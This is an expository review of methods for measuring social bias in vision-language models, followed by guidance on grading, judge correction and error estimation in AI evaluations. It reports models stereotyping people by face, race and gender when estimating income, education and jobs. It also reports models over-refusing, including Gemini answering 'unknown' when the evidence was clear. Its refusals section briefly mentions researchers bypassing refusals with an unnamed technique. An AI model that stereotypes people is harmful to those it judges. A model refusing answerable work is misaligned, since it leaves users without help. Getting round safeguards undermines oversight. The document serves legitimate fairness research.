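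For *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 photographs through Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. They had several models describe each picture, then listed the words that were unusually common for each group. GPT-4o's list includes "wig", "barrister" and "seafood" for white people, and "desk", "laptop" and "statue" for Asian people. These words probably describe what was in the pictures and are weak evidence of how GPT-4o treats either group. Gemini 1.5 Pro's lists even include "embiid" and "nowitzki", the surnames of two famous basketball players. If a model recognises a star player and estimates his income at more than $100,000, it is not stereotyping him.

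### Generated scenes and edited faces

Some researchers generate every image to keep the rest of the picture fixed. In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to draw the same scene, such as a construction worker on a site, with people of different races, genders or physical characteristics. They generated 5.4 million images and kept 170,832. In a manual check, the last filter raised the share of images that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%. That filter relied on CLIP, so it favoured images of people whose group CLIP could easily classify. The study then tested CLIP and five similar models on the filtered images, so the filter may have affected CLIP's results.

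Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a smaller set called PAIRS. It has 50 everyday scenes, each with separate images of a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. They checked the images by hand but had to accept small differences in the background.

Image generators are also biased. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) mention in *VLBiasBench* that generators tend to draw nurses as women. The benchmark's prompts specify race, age and gender and include varied descriptions of people's appearance, but a generated image of an "Asian man" still reflects how the generator tends to depict Asian men.

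*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOCUS, a set of images made from real photographs by having an image editor change only the face.

| Set | Images | What differs between groups | Realism | Generator artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisBias | 700 | Everything except the occupation | Full | None |
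| SocialCounterfactuals | 170,832 | The person, and sometimes details of the scene | Lower | Possible anywhere in the image |
| PAIRS | 200 | The person, and small background details | Lower | Possible anywhere in the image |
| FOCUS | 480 | Mainly the face | High outside the face | Mainly in the face |

Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to estimate salaries from the VisBias photographs and from their own set, FOCUS. They measured how far the answers for each racial group differed from the overall distribution using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence for Middle Eastern people was 0.0258 on VisBias and 0.0021 on FOCUS, and for Black people it was 0.0194 and 0.0039. On education, however, three of the five racial groups had higher divergence on FOCUS. The two sets also cover different occupations (only VisBias has basketball players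 and firefighters), so matching may not explain the whole difference.

### Choosing between two jobs

Many of the PAIRS scenes are deliberately ambiguous. For example, a person in hospital scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse, and the model is asked to choose one. Fraser and Kiritchenko consider the model's behaviour unbiased if it answers that the picture doesn't show which is right, or if it gives the same mix of answers for all four people. The four open-weight models they tested, all from 2023, did neither. Each chose the male-dominated job more often for men than for women.

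*GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses pictures with a correct answer. The model might see a chief executive and have to choose between "chief executive" and "executive secretary". In the United States, most chief executives are men and most executive secretaries are women. The benchmark has 486 such pairs of occupations and 34,581 pairs of questions that differ in the gender of the person shown.

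For each occupation, let the gap be the probability of the correct answer for the male version minus that for the female version. The bias for a pair of occupations is

B = ½ × (gap for the male-dominated job − gap for the female-dominated job)

Suppose a model identifies the chief executive with probability 0.80 for the man and 0.60 for the woman, and the secretary with probability 0.50 for the man and 0.70 for the woman. The gaps are 0.20 and −0.20, so B is 0.20. If the model were instead 0.10 more likely to identify either occupation when the picture showed a man, both gaps would be 0.10 and B would be 0. B therefore detects occupational stereotypes but not generally lower accuracy on pictures of women.

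The design also deals with editing traces. Some pairs start with a generated man whom an editor turns into a woman, and others start with a woman. If editing lowers accuracy equally in both directions, and there are about as many pairs of each kind, the effect cancels out.

Across 15 open-weight models, the average size of B was about 3 percentage points, but it reached 37 points for one model on dentists and dental hygienists. A low score can mean that a model ignores the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored only 1.9 points, but it chose the same letter almost every time. It was right just 52% of the time, and swapping the two options changed its accuracy by an average of 96 points. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to be more biased, and weak models like this one may explain part of that pattern.

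### Questions with an "unknown" option

VLBiasBench adapts the design of BBQ, the text-only bias benchmark mentioned earlier. Ambiguous questions lack the evidence needed for an answer, so "unknown" is correct, while disambiguated questions include that evidence. In one ambiguous item, the police have stopped the man in the picture outside an arena, which doesn't show that he committed a crime. In one disambiguated item, a disabled person is cheerfully talking to a psychologist, so the correct answer to whether the person is unhappy with life is "no".

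| Model | Ambiguous questions right | Disambiguated questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (Flan-T5-XXL) | 31.5% | 91.3% | 70.9% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 98.8% | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, on a 10% sample | 99.3% | 74.7% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.3% | 73.5% | 48.5% |

InstructBLIP and Gemini have nearly the same total for opposite reasons. InstructBLIP usually guesses when it should decline, while Gemini often declines when the evidence is clear, sometimes answering "unknown" when that isn't one of the options.

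Accuracy on these questions doesn't measure bias directly. A model that accuses everyone of a crime gets every ambiguous question about crime wrong but treats all groups alike. This may help explain why model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias tests. A tester should count how many of the wrong answers to ambiguous questions follow a stereotype and how many go against it. An even split suggests guessing, whereas 90 that follow the stereotype and 10 that go against it suggest that the model relies on it.

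Asking for a comparison can also change a model's accuracy. When Wang and colleagues added phrases such as "Compared with the man" to questions whose evidence was in the text, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 66.7% on the disambiguated questions but stayed at about 99% on the ambiguous ones.

### Direct questions and everyday tasks

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people are aware of, from implicit bias, which affects their judgement without their awareness. VisBias applies these terms to tasks, calling a test explicit if it includes a direct question about a person's income, education, politics or religion, and implicit if the model has to describe a picture or fill in a form. Neither kind of test shows whether a model is aware of anything, so "direct" and "indirect" would be more accurate names.

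The descriptions contain some evidence of gender bias. VisBias has equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, yet some models used "doctor" unusually often when describing men, and some used "nurse" unusually often when describing women.

In the form task, the model receives a picture of a form instead of a person. Five of the form's 20 fields, such as age or religion, are filled in, and the model completes the rest. From 400 forms per model, Huang and colleagues found 370 pairs of answers in which one strongly predicted the other, and people rated how biased each inference was. The raters judged it biased to infer that an athlete is Christian, for example, but not that a child is single.

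Huang and colleagues conclude that the models were more biased in the indirect tasks than in the direct ones. This comparison is weak because the tasks use different measures and the researchers counted a refusal to answer a direct question as unbiased.

Bias can also go undetected when a model's open-ended descriptions are short or neutral. In VLBiasBench, models write a story about the person in the picture, and software scores how positive each story is. The Flan-T5-XXL version of InstructBLIP had the smallest difference between racial groups, but mainly because its answers were extremely short. Wang and colleagues first asked for a story neutrally, but most models just described the picture, so they changed the prompt to ask for "a certain emotional tendency". The new prompt makes differences between groups easier to find, but it is less like ordinary use.

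### Changing only the face

FOCUS starts with 48 photographs, eight each of chief executives, doctors, nurses, lawyers, teachers and cooks. Google's Nano Banana Pro image editor made ten versions of each photograph, one for every combination of five racial groups (Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern and white) and two genders. The editor was prompted to keep the clothing, pose, background, expression and approximate age the same. Because all ten versions are edits, a model can't tell the groups apart just by detecting that an image has been edited.

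Chen and colleagues found that pixels changed about six times as much inside the face region as outside it. GPT-4o identified the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the images it checked. A vision-language model classified the expression in 12.1% of versions as different from the usual one for that photograph, but removing those versions changed the results little.

The bodies stayed the same, so some women's faces appear on men's bodies. On the salary question, the average for men was 12.9% higher than for women across all images, and 11.2% higher when the face's gender matched the original photograph's. The mismatch therefore explains little of the difference.

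| Task | What the model sees | What it must answer | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Two versions of one photograph | Who appears to earn more, who appears more educated, or whom it would be more comfortable approaching | 2,160 pairs per question, each in both orders |
| Multiple choice | One version | One of six salary brackets or four education levels | 480 images per question |
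| Salary recommendation | One version, a job title and a short biography | A salary in dollars | 24,000 combinations |

The study tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-VL2. All are older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the effect sizes may not apply to current models. DeepSeek-VL2 often gave the same multiple-choice answer whatever the picture showed, so its results are weak evidence about bias.

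The ten groups form 45 pairings in the forced choices. The table shows how often the favoured group was chosen, averaged over those pairings. Random choices would give about 56%, or slightly more where many answers are missing.

| Model | Higher income | More educated | More comfortable to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89% | 68% | 76% |
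| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

The models generally chose men as the higher earners and women as more comfortable to approach. In the income comparisons, they chose White men most of the time and Black women almost never.

The prompt behind these figures told the models to estimate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. A high figure can therefore show that a model has learned a stereotype without showing that the stereotype would affect its decisions. Forced choice also measures how consistent a preference is, not how large. A model that would estimate $90,000 for one person and $90,100 for another could choose the second person every time.

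In the multiple-choice task, all four models with usable answers put men in higher salary brackets than women on average and put most non-white groups below white people, but the evidence for these gaps is limited. When Chen and colleagues resampled the photographs to estimate uncertainty, the 95% interval excluded zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question for gender, and in four for race.

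Jensen-Shannon divergence can't be negative, and any difference between samples makes it positive, so an interval above zero is almost guaranteed. The paper nonetheless presents the fact that the intervals excluded zero in all eight cases as evidence of robustness. If the 96 images of each racial group were unrelated and a model used all six salary brackets, chance alone would produce an average score of about 5 thousandths. Gemini's scores for the five racial groups on FOCUS were between 2.1 and 4.7 thousandths.

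### Do the three tasks agree?

The salary recommendations come closest to a real decision, because the model also receives a biography. Chen and colleagues tested for effects of race, gender and their combination in each of the six occupations. The table shows how many tests had a p-value below 0.05.

| Model | Race | Gender | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
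| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

If faces had no effect, about one test in 18 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, which is what happened with GPT-5. The paper's conclusion that disparities persist is well supported for Llama and partly supported for Gemini, but these tests give little evidence of it for GPT-5. The largest gaps were for chief executives, but of these, only Llama's racial gap was statistically clear.

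Even these tests are probably too lenient. Each edited face appears with 50 biographies, and the analysis treats every combination of photograph and biography as a separate unit. If an edit happened to make one face look tired, the analysis would count that accident 50 times.

The results agree only partly across tasks. GPT-5 chose men as the higher earners in nearly all the income comparisons and put them in higher salary brackets, but its recommended salaries showed no clear gender effect. On education, it favoured men in the forced choices and women in the multiple-choice questions. These results can all be correct, because the prompts differ and a biography gives the model better evidence than a face does. But a forced-choice result can't support a claim about how a model would set salaries.

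The choice of image editor may also affect the results. Chen and colleagues used an OpenAI editor to remake 120 images from 12 of the photographs, then repeated the multiple-choice questions. For three of six combinations of model and question, the two editors gave gender gaps in the same direction in only half of the occupations, as expected by chance. The test used two photographs per occupation, too few to show which results depend on the editor.

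### Separating bias from unstable answers

Changes that shouldn't matter can also alter a model's answers. When Chen and colleagues mirrored the images, 18% of the salary answers and 9% of the education answers changed. A tester has to allow for this instability before attributing a changed answer to the person's group.

Suppose a company tests a model that shortlists job applicants. The company makes 200 matched pairs of applications, with the two in each pair identical except for the face in the photograph.

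| | Version B shortlisted | Version B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Version A shortlisted | 80 | 22 |
| Version A rejected | 8 | 90 |

The model shortlists version A in 102 pairs (51%) and version B in 88 (44%), a gap of 7 percentage points. The decision differs in 22 + 8 = 30 pairs, so the flip rate is 15%.

The 170 pairs with matching decisions don't show which version the model favours. If the face has no effect, each of the other 30 is equally likely to favour A or B. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8, in either direction, is

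p = 2 × [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,8)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.016

where C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs from 30. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Treating the versions as two unrelated groups of 200 would give a p-value of about 0.16, because that ignores the similarity within each pair.

Now suppose the company runs identical applications twice and 12% of the decisions change. About 24 of the 200 pairs would then have different decisions even if the face had no effect.

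| Measure | Observed | Expected from instability alone | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 15% | 12% | 3 points, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12) |
| Gap | 7 points | 0 | 7 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 12 |
| Exact test | p ≈ 0.016 | Already allowed for | p ≈ 0.016 |

Random changes favour A as often as B, so they make the measured gap less precise but don't create one on average. Subtracting 12 points from the gap would therefore be a mistake. But the flip rate means little without the rerun figure. A company that reported only that "changing the face altered 15% of decisions" would be attributing to the face changes that mostly happen anyway.

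The remaining 3 points have a precise meaning. Let a and b be the model's chances of shortlisting the two versions of one application. The decisions differ with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Rerunning version A changes its decision with probability 2a(1 − a), and rerunning version B does so with probability 2b(1 − b). Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from the pair's flip rate leaves

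excess flips = (a − b)²

If the face lowered every applicant's chances by exactly 7 points, the excess would be 0.07², or about half a point, which is too small to detect with 200 pairs. An excess of 3 points would mean that the face typically changes an applicant's chances by about 17 points (√0.03), helping some applicants and harming others. If the split were 15 to 15, the group gap would be zero, but the face might still determine the outcome of some applications. Running every application several times and comparing the averages would give better estimates of both the group gap and the individual effects.

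The exact test also assumes that the 200 pairs are independent. If they come from 20 photographs with ten biographies each, the company should calculate a gap for each photograph and test those 20 gaps.

### When models refuse

A model's refusals can hide differences in how it treats social groups. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused at least 98.8% of the direct multiple-choice questions in VisBias. When Huang and colleagues used a known technique for getting around refusals, GPT-4o still refused, but GPT-4V and Gemini answered, and both assigned higher education levels to men more often than to women. Ordinary users may never see such answers.

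Scoring a refusal as neutral has a similar effect. In PAIRS, choosing the male-dominated job scores 1, choosing the female-dominated job scores −1, and refusing scores 0. A model that refuses 80% of the time, but otherwise always labels men "doctor" and women "nurse", averages only 0.2 for men and −0.2 for women.

Leaving refusals out can also distort the results. Chen and colleagues discarded 35% of the comparisons about whom to approach, compared with 13% for income and 9% for education. Most of the discarded comparisons were refusals, and in the rest the model changed its choice when the order was reversed. For the question about whom to approach, the share of usable comparisons varied by about 11 percentage points between racial groups. If a group won 60% of the comparisons left after 35% were discarded, it could have won anywhere from 39% to 74% of the full set.

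A tester should therefore report refusals for each group and treat them as a finding. The exact test described earlier also works for refusals, using the number of pairs in which the model refuses only for version A and the number in which it refuses only for version B.

### Which groups, and which differences are unfair

All these tests use perceived groups. If GPT-4o labels an edited face as a Latina woman, that shows another model can read the edit as intended, but not how such a woman would describe herself or how people in another country would see her. Most of the image sets also include only two genders. In a small pilot with androgynous faces, the answers about education were much closer to those for women than for men.

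Researchers also disagree about what to keep fixed. Changing only the face shows clearly how faces affect the model's output, but people also infer someone's group from hair, clothing or a headscarf. Tests that keep clothing fixed could miss a model that penalises headscarves.

Testing one attribute at a time can miss bias against people who belong to two groups. When Howard and colleagues had CLIP retrieve pictures for "doctor", it returned slightly more women than men, but no Black women. Testing combinations takes more data and produces more false alarms. Comparing every pair among ten groups takes 45 tests, and about two would fall below p = 0.05 even if the model treated everyone alike.

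The categories are mostly American. VisBias, GenderBias-VL and PAIRS draw on US labour statistics, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their five racial groups leave out Indigenous and multiracial people. A tester in India might need to examine caste or region instead. Judge models can also add their own cultural bias when they grade free-text answers.

Whether a difference is unfair depends on the question. A salary that changes with the face is hard to defend when the job and biography stay the same. Guessing an occupation from an ambiguous picture is more contested. The biases measured in GenderBias-VL had an average correlation of 0.68 with the actual shares of men and women in each job, so a model that calls women in scrubs nurses may often be right, but it will mislabel the women who are doctors. In medicine, a patient's group can be relevant to a diagnosis, as with the disease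 rates in Vohra's study. A tester should decide which differences count as failures before seeing the results, and a clinician should help decide for medical questions.

### From test answers to harm

None of these six studies followed the people affected by a system in use. Chen and colleagues cite research closer to real decisions, which found that applicants' photographs can influence a model's hiring judgements. To check its own product for this, a company should test it with the product's prompt, realistic applications and the actual decision, such as whether to shortlist someone. A gap of 7 percentage points would then mean about 700 fewer people shortlisted for every 10,000 applicants. If the photograph has no legitimate role in the decision, the simplest remedy is to withhold it from the model, although the text may still reveal the applicant's group.

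Developers also use these benchmarks to measure attempts to reduce bias, which makes improved scores harder to interpret. In *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) shift a model's internal representation of a person towards other groups and blend the resulting answers. They report that this cut gender bias on GenderBias-VL by an average of 61%. Blending answers across groups directly reduces the difference that matched images are used to measure. It would take a separate test on hiring or medical decisions to find out whether the method also makes those fairer.

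## Grading answers, estimating error and reporting results

Every test described so far needs a way to decide which answers are right. A short program can do this when the tester knows the valid answers in advance, such as a letter, a count, or "yes" and "no". The program should accept different forms of the same answer ("4", "four", "4 chairs") and, for measurements, any value within a set tolerance.

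Matching can still fail if a model words its answer unexpectedly. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions. One model, CogVLM GG, scored −0.15 on its written answers, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.35 when the researchers instead used the option it gave the highest probability. A tester should separately count the answers that matching cannot interpret, and read some of them. Requiring a single letter avoids the problem but can leave a model no way to decline, as OpenAI found when images were missing.

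Descriptions, explanations and refusals vary too much in wording to grade by string matching, so a person or a judge model has to grade them. For example, "The label is too blurred" and "I'd need a sharper scan" are both refusals, and no list of phrases will cover every way of refusing.

### Validating a judge

To validate a judge, people label a random sample of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended products exist in a catalogue, and reports that its labelling form displayed the verdict. Seeing the verdict makes people more likely to agree with it, so the judge looks more accurate.

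Raw agreement can mislead when one label is rare. If 5% of replies are abstentions, a judge that never flags an abstention still agrees with people 95% of the time. Its kappa, the chance-corrected score used earlier for consistency, is 0. The tester should also report how many true abstentions the judge finds and how many other answers it wrongly flags. In the catalogue study, the judge made 24 mistakes, but they shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points because 16 of them cancelled each other out.

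A second judge from another developer can reveal problems that a single judge's intervals don't show. In *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the same answers out of 10. As the questions got harder, CogVLM2's average rose from 8.17 to 8.41 according to GPT-4o but fell from 8.58 to 7.80 according to Claude. Each average had a margin of error of about 0.1, because the intervals accounted for the choice of questions but not the choice of judge. Human labels are needed to determine which trend is real.

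The model that grades the answers should not be the one that wrote the items. A model that misread an image when writing the answer key will probably accept the same misreading from another model. A judge may also favour models from its own developer, so the tester should compare the judge's errors on those models with its errors on others. The catalogue study did this and found almost no difference.

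### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge finds 90% of true abstentions, wrongly flags 5% of other answers, and reports that a model abstained on 20% of 1,000 questions. If the true rate is θ, then

0.20 = 0.90θ + 0.05(1 − θ), which gives θ = (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 17.6%

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, the same correction applied earlier to judges of reasoning traces. This judge overestimates the abstention rate when the true rate is below a third and underestimates it above that. It also shrinks differences between models, so a true gap of 20 points is measured as 17.

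The 90% and 5% are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include their uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

Here p is the reported rate, n is the number of answers graded, s is the share of true abstentions correctly flagged, and f is the share of other answers wrongly flagged. The counts m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of answers that people labelled as true abstentions and as other answers. A random sample of 200 answers would contain about 35 abstentions and 165 other answers.

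| Method | Abstention rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 answers | 20.0% | ±2.5 points |
| Judge with correction from 200 human labels | 17.6% | ±4.8 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 17.6% | ±5.3 points |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest margin, but grading more answers would only narrow it around the wrong number. The judge also adds little to the human labels, since the corrected margin would be ±3.8 points even with unlimited judge-graded answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. None was accurate enough to make the corrected result more precise than the same number of human labels alone.

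With too few labels, the correction can give impossible or imprecise results. In the catalogue study, one dataset had three labels of one kind, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labels for each of two conditions, and the corrected difference between them could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 points.

The correction can also make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models on text-only biology questions with known answers.

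| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction divides by s − f, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it greatly magnified small errors for Gemma. PPI++ starts from the accuracy on the human-labelled answers and uses the judge only to adjust it. It put the right model ahead but overstated the lead. A tester should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for every model and make a weaker claim if s − f is low for any of them.

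### Whose judgement counts as correct

These corrections assume that each answer has one true label. That is reasonable for a blurred price tag but not for the quality of a convenience-store meal, which people in the United States and mainland China tend to judge differently. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOIR DIRE, a benchmark built from such cases. It has 626 generated images, half with American subjects and half with matching Chinese ones. Each image comes with a question that people answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

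Five US and five mainland Chinese annotators rated every image. Annotators within each group agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect), but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12, and the ratings differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups recognised which culture each image showed, so their disagreement was about the image's merits.

Six judge models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, then rated the images. The table shows how far, on average, their ratings were from each group's.

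| | From US ratings | From Chinese ratings |
|---|---|---|
| American images | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese images | 1.83 | 0.94 |

Lee, Sharma and colleagues identify two failures. In the calibration failure, judges rarely use the bottom of the scale. Only 6–16% of their ratings were 1 or 2, and on the 213 images that US annotators rated 1 or 2, the judges gave those ratings at most 24% of the time. In the orientation failure, judges default to one culture's norms. When the prompt told them to answer as Americans, five of the six judges still rated Chinese images closer to the Chinese ratings. Adding five rated examples to the prompt made this worse.

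The evidence for a separate orientation failure is weaker. A judge that seldom rates images below 3 will usually be closer to the more generous group, whatever its cultural leanings. The published averages imply that US annotators rated American images at least 0.9 points higher than Chinese annotators did, and the judges' ratings of those images were slightly closer to the US ratings. Low ratings also remained rare with the American persona, so their scarcity could still explain much of the apparent orientation failure. A cleaner test would use Chinese images that US annotators rate higher than Chinese annotators do.

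A judge's "agreement with humans" depends on which humans did the labelling. Averaging the groups' ratings doesn't solve this, because if one group gives an image 1 and the other gives it 5, a judge that rates everything 3 will match the average exactly. The tester should report agreement with each group separately, especially in social-bias tests where a judge decides whether a description is respectful. Ten bicultural annotators aged 24 to 30 can't represent two countries, but their ratings are enough to show that a single human standard can hide a real disagreement.

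*Lost in Translation* tested 22 vision-language judges in 25 languages and found that their performance varied substantially across languages, so a judge validated in English needs a separate check in Thai before it grades Thai answers.

### When several items share an image

Suppose a benchmark asks four questions about each of 250 images, and a model gets 80% of the 1,000 items right. If the items were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. But a model that misreads a dark photograph may get all four of its questions wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same image, the variance grows by a factor of

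1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9

The 1,000 items then provide as much information as about 526 independent ones (1,000/1.9). The standard error is 1.3 × √1.9 ≈ 1.7 points, and the 95% margin is ±3.4 points instead of ±2.5. At a correlation of 1, the extra questions would add no information, and the effective sample size would be 250.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated that, for reading tests with several questions per passage, allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one test and 1.10 times as large on another. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical standard errors in language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small, so the correct ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

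A cluster bootstrap avoids estimating the correlation. The tester draws 250 images at random from the original 250, allowing repeats, and keeps all four questions for each image. The tester then recalculates the score. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. The same method works for AUROC or robust accuracy. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) resamples whole driving scenes because its matched questions can come from the same scene. If a judge graded the answers, each draw should also vary the judge's error rates, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026).

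### Repeated runs

Running every question several times reduces only part of the error. For n independent questions with K runs each, Miller separates two sources:

variance = (variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n

In his example, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but reducing it by more than two-thirds requires new questions, however many runs are used. The tester should average the runs for each question before calculating the standard error, because four runs of 1,000 questions do not give 4,000 independent items.

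Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeating the questions, even on models that allow it. In the same example with true/false questions, the variance at temperature zero is as high as for a single run at the normal temperature, and repeating the questions no longer reduces it.

These intervals treat the questions as a sample from many similar ones. If the tester cares only about the questions in the test, the variance between questions no longer counts toward the error. A report should state whether its results apply to similar questions or only to those tested. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists common faults including hidden assumptions, badly estimated uncertainty and confusion between different notions of performance.

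### Comparing models and subgroups

Two models that answer the same items tend to find the same ones hard, which makes their difference more certain than their separate scores suggest. If the correlation between their scores is r, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Suppose one model scores 80% and another 84% on the benchmark with 250 images. Their 95% intervals overlap (76.6–83.4% and 80.9–87.1%), but with r = 0.5, the interval for the 4-point difference is 0.7 to 7.3, which excludes zero. Ignoring the pairing would widen it to −0.6 to 8.6. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) likewise notes of its own results that overlapping intervals are not a significance test. For single right-or-wrong answers, the exact test used earlier for matched faces can also compare two models. When items share images, the tester can resample the images and recalculate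 both scores each time.

Testing many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. If a model performs equally well on 20 types of image, testing each at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when the tests are independent. To limit this risk with Holm's method, the tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. The software described in *evalci* (2026) applies this method to every comparison, so users can't correct only for the ones they choose to report.

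Small subgroups also have wide margins of error. In the example above, an image type with 25 pictures and 100 questions would have a margin of about ±11 points, so finding no clear difference between it and other types is weak evidence that the model treats them alike.

### Combining results into one score

PARC's 22 models answered questions from seven datasets, in their original form and with up to 11 changes to the wording or image. To summarise the results, Schmalfuss and colleagues multiply two measures:

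reliability = (2 × accuracy − 1) × certainty

Certainty is measured with conformal prediction, and is 1 if a question's prediction set contains one option and 0 if it contains all of them. Reliability moves towards 1 when the model is certain and right, and towards −1 when it is certain and wrong. A model that is right half the time has a reliability of 0, however certain it is.

When only one option is correct, random guessing gives an average accuracy of 50% with two options, 33% with three and 25% with four. Negating a question can also change the chance level, because "Which object is not red?" may have two right answers out of three. Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore rescale accuracy above chance, using the same formula as the earlier correction for text-only scores. Before rescaling, models seemed to do better on negated MMBench questions than on the originals. After rescaling, they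 did worse on the negated questions, which matches the result on a dataset where chance was 50% for both versions. This rescaling is worth using even without PARC's combined score.

The combined score can hide large differences, as on MIT-Attributes, a set of questions comparing two images:

| Model | Accuracy | Rescaled accuracy | Certainty | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM2 | 82.5% | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
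| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66% | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

CogVLM2 makes about half as many mistakes, yet the two models have nearly the same reliability.

The order of calculation also matters. Suppose two models each get 75 of 100 questions right, with a certainty of 1 on 50 questions and 0 on the rest. The first is certain only when it is right, while the second is certain on all 25 of its wrong answers and 25 of its right ones. Applying the formula to each model's average accuracy and average certainty gives both models 0.25. Applying it to each question and then averaging gives the first model 0.50 and the second 0.

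Schmalfuss and colleagues also state that a reliability of 0.3 guarantees at least a 30% improvement over chance. For datasets where chance isn't 50%, they raise accuracy to the power that turns chance into 50%, and the guarantee can then fail. On MMBench, where chance is 27%, a fully certain model with 60% accuracy would have a reliability of 0.53 but close only 45% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy.

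A combined score makes sense when someone is choosing a system for one purpose and can put a cost on each kind of error. If accepting a wrong answer costs £50 and referring an item to a person costs £5, a model with 10 accepted errors and 5 referrals per 100 items costs £525, and one with 4 accepted errors and 40 referrals costs £400. Without such costs, separate scores for accuracy, consistency, calibration and abstention are more useful, because readers with different needs weigh them differently.

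### Keeping items out of training data

Keeping test items private, as recommended earlier, makes them less likely to end up in a model's training data. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with large vision-language models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders can't check private items for errors, and testing a closed model sends the questions to its developer.

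Alternatively, the tester can generate new items if a simulator or template can produce scenes with known answers. A lower score on the new items suggests memorisation only if they are no harder than the old ones. The tester can check this with a model trained before the old items became public, which should do equally well on both sets if they are equally hard.

### What a report must state

- **Model:** the exact version, the test date, and whether the tester used an app or the developer interface.
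- **Prompts:** the full text, including any system instructions and permission to decline.
- **Sampling:** the temperature or other settings, the number of runs per item and how the tester combined them.
- **Reasoning:** the effort setting or token budget, and whether any trace is the original or a summary.
- **Images:** the resolution sent, any resizing or cropping, and any tools the model could use on them.
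- **Items:** the number of items and of separate images or scenes, their source, and whether they are public.
- **Baselines:** the text-only score and the score expected from guessing.
- **Missing answers:** refusals, abstentions and unreadable replies, counted separately and broken down by group in social-bias tests.
- **Judge:** its version and prompt, both error rates for each model tested, the number of human labels, who the labellers were, and whether the results are corrected.
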